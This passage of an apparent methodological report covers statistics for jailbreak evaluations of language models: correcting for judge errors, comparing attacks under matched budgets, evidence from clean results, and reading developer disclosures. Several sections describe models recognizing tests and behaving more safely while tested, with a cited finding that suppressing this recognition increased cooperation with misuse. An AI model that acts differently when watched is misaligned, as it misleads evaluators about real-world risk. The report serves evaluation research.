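$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_{RG})\approx\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-\mu)^2\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_0}+\mu^2\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_1}}{(1-a-b)^2}.$$

The three terms in the numerator come from the observed rate, the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate. When $\mu$ is small, the false-negative term is close to zero, but the false-positive term stays near its maximum.

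Suppose the judge flags 5.3% of 1,000 responses, and the evaluator has estimated its error rates from 87 safe and 85 unsafe responses, as in the Gemini sample. The corrected rate is 1.0%, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Even judging an unlimited number of responses would only reduce the standard error to 3.1 points. The observed rate is only 0.7 points above the estimated false-positive rate, and one more false alarm among the 87 safe responses would make the corrected rate negative. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take at least 3,400 hand-labeled safe responses.

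The corrected rate's denominator is $J=1-a-b$, known as Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. A smaller $J$ magnifies every error in the numerator, so the variance grows as $1/J^2$. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking $J$ before trusting any corrected rate.

Some published estimates are negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an evaluation of recommendation systems, estimated one false-positive rate from three labeled examples, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing, although people had confirmed 23 defects. When a judge flags nothing, the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's error rates.

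Some evaluators replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does, but this biases the estimate upward. With a true rate of 1% and a standard error of 3.3 points, an evaluator would report zero in about 38% of tests, and the average reported rate would be 1.9%. An interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge is more informative. That paper computes one by redrawing the judge's error rates along with the data, and Lee and colleagues provide a formula.

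### When error rates don't carry over

An evaluator who reuses old estimates of $a$ and $b$ assumes that the judge makes mistakes as often on the new responses as on the old ones. Recent studies give good reasons to doubt this.

The choice of judge alone can change the result completely. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, each labeled by three people. According to the majority of these labels, about 45% of the responses were harmful. Gao reports precision and recall (the share of harmful responses that the judge flags), from which the other rates follow:

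| Judge | Share flagged | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for the task | 53% | 16% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5 mini, prompted to judge | 36% | 13% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted to judge | 8% | 1% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted to judge | 3% | 1% | 94% |

The three prompted judges are small models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a stronger judge may do much better. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) checked GPT-5 mini on attacks that hide a request in encoded text or images, and found that it wrongly flagged 5% and missed 23%, close to the leaderboard's figures.

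The style of a response can also change the judge's verdict. Gao added harmless text around otherwise unchanged harmful responses. At least one such addition reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of the responses that the prompted judges had correctly flagged, compared with 3.4% for the trained classifier. A target model that complies but surrounds its answer with apologies may therefore look safer than one that complies plainly.

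Gao suggests multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. This gives $(1-b)\mu$, which is too low if the judge misses many jailbreaks. The method also needs the precision for the population under test, because precision falls as jailbreaks become rarer. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5% on Gao's sample. If only 5% of responses were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 20% of responses, and only 24% of those would be harmful. Multiplying 20% by 83.5% gives 16.7%, more than three times the true rate, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 5%.

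Schwinn and colleagues studied how judges' accuracy changes with the attack and the target model. They collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five attacks. They tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. When requests included no attack, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Averaged over all judges and conditions, accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

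These judges may do better than chance on ordinary test data. People labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Suppose that first judge flags 4% of all safe responses. A second judge that wrongly flags half of those and no other safe responses has a false-positive rate of 2% overall, but 50% on the filtered sample. The study shows that judges are unreliable on ambiguous responses and that the difficulty depends on the attack and the model, but its error rates can't be used as $a$ and $b$ in a correction.

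Error rates that differ between target models are especially harmful when the evaluator corrects two models with the same figures. Fiedler tested this on answers to exam questions. For biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5, and a comparison using shared error rates favored the wrong model with high confidence. In jailbreak tests, suppose the judge never raises a false alarm on a model whose true jailbreak rate is 3%. With the same miss rate as before, it flags 2.3% of responses, and correcting that figure with Gemini's error rates gives an estimate of −3.3%.

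### Labeling a random subset by hand

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's rate using human labels from the same test, so it doesn't need error rates from another test. The judge labels every response, and people label a random subset. The method then subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels on that subset from the judge's overall rate. Suppose the judge flags 11.7% of 10,000 responses. On a random 1,000 of them, it also flags 11.7%, but people find only 10.0% unsafe. The estimate is $11.7\%-1.7\%=10.0\%$.

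In the version of Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, a person labels each response with probability $\pi$. Let $\hat Y_i$ be the judge's label, $Y_i$ the person's, and $\xi_i$ 1 if the person labels response $i$ and 0 otherwise. The estimator is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(\hat Y_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi}(Y_i-\hat Y_i)\right).$$

This is the formula that corrects predictions for abandoned attacks, with the judge's label as the prediction, so it stays unbiased however bad the judge is. Its variance is

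$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac1N\left(\mu(1-\mu)+e\left(\frac1\pi-1\right)\right),\qquad e=\mu b+(1-\mu)a,$$

where $e$ is the share of responses on which the judge is wrong. For a rate within $K$ attempts, $Y_i$ is the outcome of a whole series of attempts, so a person may have to read all $K$ responses to one prompt.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with Rogan-Gladen and with a tuned version. The tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by a number $\lambda$, which is small when the judge is uninformative:

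$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\bar Y_{\text{labeled}}+\lambda\left(\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{rest}}-\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{labeled}}\right).$$

The bars are averages over the hand-labeled responses and over the rest. With $\lambda=0$, only the hand labels count. With the best $\lambda$, the variance is that of the hand labels alone multiplied by $1-(1-\pi)\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For 10,000 responses, 1,000 hand labels and the Gemini error rates, the standard errors in percentage points are:

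| True rate | Hand labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.31 | 1.01 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 1.58 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 1.15 |

When the true jailbreak rate is 1%, the untuned method has twice the error of ignoring the judge. The judge mislabels 4.8% of responses, mostly through false alarms, and correcting for these mistakes adds more noise than the judge's labels remove. Tuning prevents this added error, but the tuned method is barely more accurate than ignoring the judge.

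Rogan-Gladen does worst in every row, which agrees with a proof by Chen and colleagues that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues also work out when Rogan-Gladen beats hand labels alone. Even with unlimited judged responses and a judge that is right 95% of the time on both safe and unsafe responses, Rogan-Gladen beats hand labels only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%.

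Rogan-Gladen works even if the labeled responses have a different jailbreak rate from the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same. Prediction-powered inference needs labels on a random subset of the test itself. If an evaluator instead used an older set in which half the responses were unsafe, the average difference between the labels and the judge's verdicts would be +10.1 points. Adding that to an observed 5.3% gives 15.4%, when the true rate is 1%.

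### Dividing money between the judge and people

A judge's verdict is cheap but a hand label is expensive, so the evaluator has to choose what share of responses to label. Let a verdict cost $c_j$ and a hand label $c_h$. Angelopoulos and colleagues minimize the variance for a fixed expected budget $N(c_j+\pi c_h)$ and find

$$\pi^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_j}{c_h}\cdot\frac{e}{\mu(1-\mu)-e}},$$

provided $e$ is less than $\mu(1-\mu)\,c_h/(c_h+c_j)$. Otherwise the judge isn't worth using, and people should label every response.

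Suppose a hand label costs 100 times as much as a verdict, ignoring the cost of the target model's responses. With the Gemini error rates and a true rate of 50%, the best share of responses to label by hand is 12%. A budget that would buy 1,000 hand labels, with a standard error of 1.6 points, instead covers about 7,750 verdicts and 920 hand labels, which lowers the standard error to 1.3 points. At a true rate of 10%, the best share is 17% and the gain is smaller. At true rates below about 6%, the untuned method does better without this judge.

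The judge can still help at low rates by guiding which responses people label. As with choosing which prompts to test, the probability of labeling a response should be proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on it. Angelopoulos and colleagues cap this probability at 1. At a true rate of 1%, the judge flags about 530 of 10,000 responses, and 86% of those flags are false alarms. Of the 9,470 responses it passes, only 0.26% are unsafe. Under this rule, people therefore label almost every flagged response.

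Labeling all 530 flagged responses and a random 470 of the passed ones gives a standard error of 0.24 points, compared with 0.66 for labeling 1,000 responses at random. Hand labels alone would need about 1,700 responses to match the 0.24-point error. Most of the remaining error comes from jailbreaks that the judge missed. The 470 passed responses have a 29% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate will be around 0.75%.

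Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rules on comparisons between chatbots. To reach a typical error of 5 points, targeted labeling needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive labels alone. However, the expensive labels in that test came from a larger language model, and the rules' settings came from earlier comparisons of other chatbots. The gains were smaller when they instead used the first 200 expensive labels to estimate the settings. On a question-answering task with human labels, targeted labeling was little better than random selection because the cheap judge's confidence did not predict its mistakes well.

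## What can be concluded from a low rate or from a difference between two rates?

A lower jailbreak rate can mean that a model is safer, but it can also mean that the attacker had fewer attempts, the judge was stricter about what counted as a jailbreak, or the model detected the test. A rate near zero doesn't by itself show that a model is safe, because a weak test produces that result for safe and unsafe models alike.

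### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. They define these quantities through a threat model, which states what counts as a successful attack, how often attackers pursue each harmful request, and what access and resources attackers have. They compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for a new drug but after three years for an old one. A higher survival rate for the new drug would not show that it is better, even if the trial enrolled more patients.

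A published comparison of jailbreaks reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on Llama 2 13B. The study took 392 responses per request for its own method and counted the request as jailbroken if the most promising one succeeded, but it took only one response per request for the rival. With 392 attempts, even a prompt that succeeds with probability $p(x)=0.01$ per attempt will succeed at least once with probability $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better. A fairer test would also have tried 392 of the rival's prompts per request.

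The team also measured how often repeated requests succeed without any attack. They sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study with the same requests and about as many attempts, the best of 17 attacks reached 88%, with a margin of 4 points, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Still, a high success rate within 50 attempts is little evidence that an attack works unless it exceeds the rate for 50 attempts without the attack.

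### The effect of budgets and judges

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much budgets and judges affect such comparisons. They ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. In one condition, each attack kept its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target model. In the other, every attack had at most ten exchanges and could not start over. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. On GPT-5, the jailbreak rates were:

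| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| B | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| C | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| D | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| E | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Attack B ranks second and attack E last with the original settings, but they swap ranks with the common budget and the stricter rule. The stricter rule may be somewhat unfair to attacks with lenient judges, because the team rejudged existing outputs. An attack that stopped when its own judge accepted a weak response might have produced a stronger one if it had continued.

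He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 attacks the same maximum number of responses from the target, counting refusals and warm-up responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, one attack succeeded more often than another within five responses (60.5% against 43.5%) but less often within 100 (91.5% against 96.0%). In a ranking of eight attacks averaged over five target models, another attack came eighth with one response, third with five and sixth with 100.

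The Llama comparison used 200 requests. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 17-point lead is about 3.5 standard errors and the later 4.5-point deficit is slightly less than two. The data are therefore strong evidence that the lead disappeared, but weaker evidence that the order reversed. He and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences. Their intervals account for variation from the choice of requests, but not from rerunning an attack or changing the judge.

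He and colleagues also counted calls to helper models. In another test on the same model, one attack reached a 60% rate with a single response per request but made 17 calls to a helper model. Another needed up to 13 responses but only seven helper calls. Which attack is better depends on whether the attacker is more limited in responses or in helper calls, so a threat model has to specify both limits.

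Using the same judge for both rates removes one source of confusion, but only if the judge's instructions are also worded identically. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the harmful-response rate for the model DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of one judge's instructions.

Comparing two models with the same judge can still mislead if the judge makes different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right on 80% of responses from each. The observed rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first model and misses more jailbreaks on the second. They also cite real results in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models. A rule-based judge gave rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet,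 while a language model judge gave 64% and 36%.

### Two models on the same prompts

When both models face the same prompts, an evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the outcomes for the two models on one prompt, with 1 for unsafe output and 0 otherwise. With $n$ randomly drawn prompts, the difference between the observed rates has variance

$$\frac1n\left(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\sigma_{AB}\right),$$

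where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two outcomes and $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, which is positive if the same prompts tend to work on both models. Separate samples of prompts would have no covariance to subtract.

Suppose an evaluator tries 200 prompts once on an old model and once on its successor. The old model produces unsafe output for 50 of them (25%) and the new one for 36 (18%). If the evaluator had used separate samples, the standard error of the 7-point difference would be 4.1 points, and the 95% interval would run from −1 to 15. Now suppose that 30 prompts worked on both models, so 20 worked only on the old one and 6 only on the new one. The paired standard error is

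$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{20+6-\frac{(20-6)^2}{200}}=0.025,$$

or 2.5 points, and the interval runs from 2 to 12. Separate samples would need about 2.7 times as many prompts for the same precision.

McNemar's test uses only the 26 prompts on which the models differed. If the models had the same jailbreak rate, either model would be equally likely to be the one jailbroken on each of these prompts. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would then occur about 0.9% of the time. This is strong evidence if the comparison was the only one planned, but weaker if the evaluator picked it from many. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies the test to all 45 pairs of ten models, so it lowers the usual 5% threshold to 0.11%, which the 0.9% in this example would not meet.

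To judge whether two attacks tested on the same requests differ in success rate, an evaluator needs the result on each request, not just the overall rates. In the last column of the GPT-5 table, attack C succeeded on about 11 more requests than attack E. If C succeeded on every request that E did, all 11 requests on which they differed would favor C, and a split this uneven would have about a 0.1% probability if the attacks had equal success rates. If 30 requests were jailbroken only by C and 19 only by E, the probability would be about 15%. The published percentages are consistent with both cases.

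With $m$ attempts per prompt on each model, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac1n\left(\operatorname{Var}\big(p_A(X)-p_B(X)\big)+\frac{W_A+W_B}{m}\right),$$

where $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the within-prompt variances. If two models have the same $p(x)$ on every prompt, the first term is zero and only the total number of attempts matters. For two such models in the two-group population, 100 prompts with ten attempts each give a paired standard error of 1.6 points, the same as 1,000 prompts tried once. With separate samples of 100 prompts, it would be 3.8 points. Wang likewise finds that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

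The prompts are still the unit of analysis. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares models on ten prompts, with at least 240 responses to each, so it bases its pooled test on the ten differences in rates, one per prompt.

In an unpaired comparison, finding no difference may be only weak evidence that two rates are similar. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) randomly assigned 961 prompts to GPT-5.1 and 289 others to GPT-4. Adjusted for prompt severity, the rates were 11.2% and 11.8%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to 5.1 points, so the true gap could be almost half as large as either rate.

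Comparisons are even harder when rates are low. Suppose a new version halves a 1% jailbreak rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test of 520 separate prompts per model would detect the drop only 23% of the time, and that an 80% chance of detection takes about 3,700 prompts per model. Using the same prompts on both versions could reduce the number needed to about 1,350, but only in the best case, where every prompt that works on the new version also worked on the old one.

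### The evidence in finding nothing

A test that finds no jailbreaks gives an upper bound on the rate for the tested population, about 1% after 300 different prompts. Kaur asks how much such a result should change someone's belief that a model is dangerous. The answer depends on how likely the test was to find a problem if there was one.

Suppose the model poses either an elevated risk or an acceptable one. Let $q_1$ be the probability that one trial produces unsafe output if the risk is elevated, and $q_0$ the probability if it is acceptable. After $n$ independent trials without unsafe output, the odds that the risk is elevated are multiplied by

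$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

A factor near 1 means that the result is almost worthless. Take $q_1=1\%$ and $q_0=0.5\%$. After 520 prompts without a failure, the factor is 0.07, which turns an even chance of elevated risk into a 7% chance. If both rates are ten times lower, the factor is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%. The rarer the harm, the less surprising it is to find none:

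| Elevated rate | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 |

In each row, the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

Kaur disagrees with critics who conclude from such figures that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If 520 prompts produce no unsafe responses, that is substantial evidence against a 1% rate. Even a single unsafe response would favor the lower rate by a factor of almost 7, because a model with a 1% rate would usually produce about five. To test for a low enough rate, however, evaluators would need more prompts than anyone can run, and Kaur argues that they should then rely on other evidence.

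Skilled red-teamers can get better evidence than an ordinary benchmark from far fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that finds unsafe output in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If each benchmark prompt had a 0.1% chance of producing unsafe output from a dangerous model and a 0.05% chance from an acceptable one, the benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no unsafe output to match this. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the responses to earlier ones. A second trial would have to start afresh, with no information shared between the two.

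A jailbreak rate alone doesn't show how well a test distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones, even when the attack is powerful. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of both dangerous and acceptable models, then $\Lambda_0=1$ and a failed campaign is no evidence about which kind of model was tested.

### Positive controls and test recognition

To estimate $q_1$, the evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. If the procedure rarely finds the weakness in that model, it probably wouldn't have found it in the target either. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests find the weakness.

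The control needs enough trials to estimate $q_1$ precisely. If nine of ten campaigns against it succeed, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for $q_1$ runs from 56% to 99.7%. With $q_0$ at 10%, a failed campaign against the target divides the odds by nine if $q_1$ is 90%, but only by about two if $q_1$ is 56%. Measuring $q_0$ is harder because the evaluator needs models whose risk is known to be acceptable. If only an upper limit on $q_0$ is available, using that limit gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

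The control must also resemble the weakness the evaluator is worried about. A planted flaw may be easier to trigger than one that arose by accident in training, in which case the measured $q_1$ would be too high.

The estimate of $q_1$ can also be too high if the target recognizes tests. Suppose the procedure finds the weakness in 90% of campaigns against the control, but a dangerous target recognizes 80% of campaigns and behaves safely in those. Its true $q_1$ is 18%. With $q_0$ still at 10%, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by 0.91 instead of 0.11.

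More testing may not help if the model recognizes the whole test as a test. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of doing so and behaving safely throughout. It then has at least a 20% chance of a clean result, however many prompts the test contains. A clean result can therefore reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by at most a factor of five. This is a simple case of a limit Kaur describes, in which a single strategy adopted by the model restricts how much we can learn from all the trials together.

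Some evidence suggests that results change when a model recognizes it is being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior, particularly cooperation with misuse. The model may therefore be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggested. Altering a model's internal activity can have other effects too, so the experiment doesn't give an exact correction for a jailbreak rate.

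### Tracking change between versions

A rate can be useful even when nobody knows how it relates to real attacks. If an evaluator tests every version of a model with the same prompts, budget and judge, a rise from 2% to 6% is a warning. The prompts don't have to represent future attackers, as long as the test still measures the same thing.

Benchmark prompts can differ greatly from what users send. Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks to 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

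Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, developed a method for this kind of tracking. It uses a fixed set of questions, including 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, and two checks on the test itself. The first compares two samples of responses from an unchanged model, which should show no difference. The second is a positive control, in which Kaplan trained two small open-weight models on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful to see what size of change the test could detect.

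The test found no difference between samples of the same model and could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. But the positive control showed that the result can depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B's answers did not change measurably even when three quarters of its training data was harmful, and the change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same model's behavior shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on would have reported no change at harmful shares up to three quarters. A fixed test therefore has to specify the reasoning setting, and Kaplan recommends testing both ways.

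Combining many kinds of behavior into one score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds, Kaplan found clear shifts in two, but the overall score did not change.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after the change. This is nearly right for a jailbreak rate, since with constant error rates the observed difference has the right sign but is too small. But the error rates may change if the new version phrases its answers differently.

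How often a model recognizes that it is being tested can also change from one version to the next. Suppose a model produces unsafe output on 10% of attempts when it does not recognize a test, and never when it does. If recognition rises from 20% to 60% of attempts, the measured rate falls from 8% to 4% even though the model's behavior outside tests hasn't changed. Kaplan checked for such an effect and found that the questions most like tests shifted at least as much as the others, but could not rule it out.

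The choice of prompts can favor the new version too. Suppose an evaluator tries prompts from the two-group population once on the old model and keeps only those that worked. About 98% of the kept prompts are easy, and a second attempt on the same old model succeeds only 49% of the time. If the evaluator compares the new version with the original record, in which every kept prompt worked, the rate will seem to have fallen by about half even if the two models are identical. Retesting the old version removes this error. The kept prompts still favor the new version if the two versions have different weaknesses, because they were all chosen for working on the old one. To avoid this, the evaluator has to choose the prompts without looking at either model's results.

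### What developers report

To interpret a published rate, a reader needs to know which prompts it covers, how many attempts each received, when testing stopped, how often the judge was wrong and how wide the interval is. In a preliminary review of nine developer disclosures published between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and tests. None of the nine disclosures reported how much the results of related tests tended to agree.

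Exact counts can still be ambiguous. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, which reported harmful output in 4 of 328 cases. Each case is a prompt for which Anthropic sampled five responses. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with harmful output is 0.3% to 3.1%, but readers cannot calculate from these figures what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur proposes a reporting template that would fix this, with entries for the unit of analysis, the exact counts, the number of responses per prompt and the success rate on a positive control. The template has no separate entry for the judge's error rates or the stopping rule, although both can distort a rate by more than the width of its interval.

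In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even with only 50 independent requests per model, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 17 to 48 percentage points.

The two percentages alone are much weaker evidence of Astra's resistance to a persistent attacker. If every response that isn't a refusal counts as a jailbreak, the single-attempt rate is 8.5%. The chance of at least one jailbreak in ten independent attempts could be anywhere from 8.5% to 59%, depending on how $p(x)$ varies across requests. The size of the improvement also depends on how OpenAI chose the requests. In a separate safety summary, OpenAI says that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to challenging requests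 drawn from real use and human red-teaming. If those requests were challenging because earlier models had failed on them, the comparison would favor Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider that result alongside the findings on test recognition. The same caution applies equally to jailbreak tests.

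In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported a harmless-response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 points, on requests that violated its policies. Since testing the previous model, it had added policy areas and replaced a small share of the prompts. The margin of error can't account for these changes, so a fair comparison of the two models requires running the older one on the new set of prompts.

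The same issue may affect a 2026 comparison. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of violating requests, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluation had added a category for illegal and controlled substances and rearranged some others. If there were 16 equally weighted categories and the models were equally safe in the other 15, a harmless-response rate of about 77% in the new category could produce the whole drop. This explanation fails if Anthropic ran both models on the new set.

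A test set that never changes gradually becomes less representative of current attacks, and models may be trained on its prompts, so developers have good reason to update it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, says the company updated the tracking and surveillance part of its multi-turn tests to keep up with new threats. A developer can keep the comparison between models valid by running both the old and new models on both the old and new prompts at each update. Comparing the two models on the old prompts shows whether performance on the earlier test changed, and comparing the old model's results on the two sets shows how much harder the new test is.
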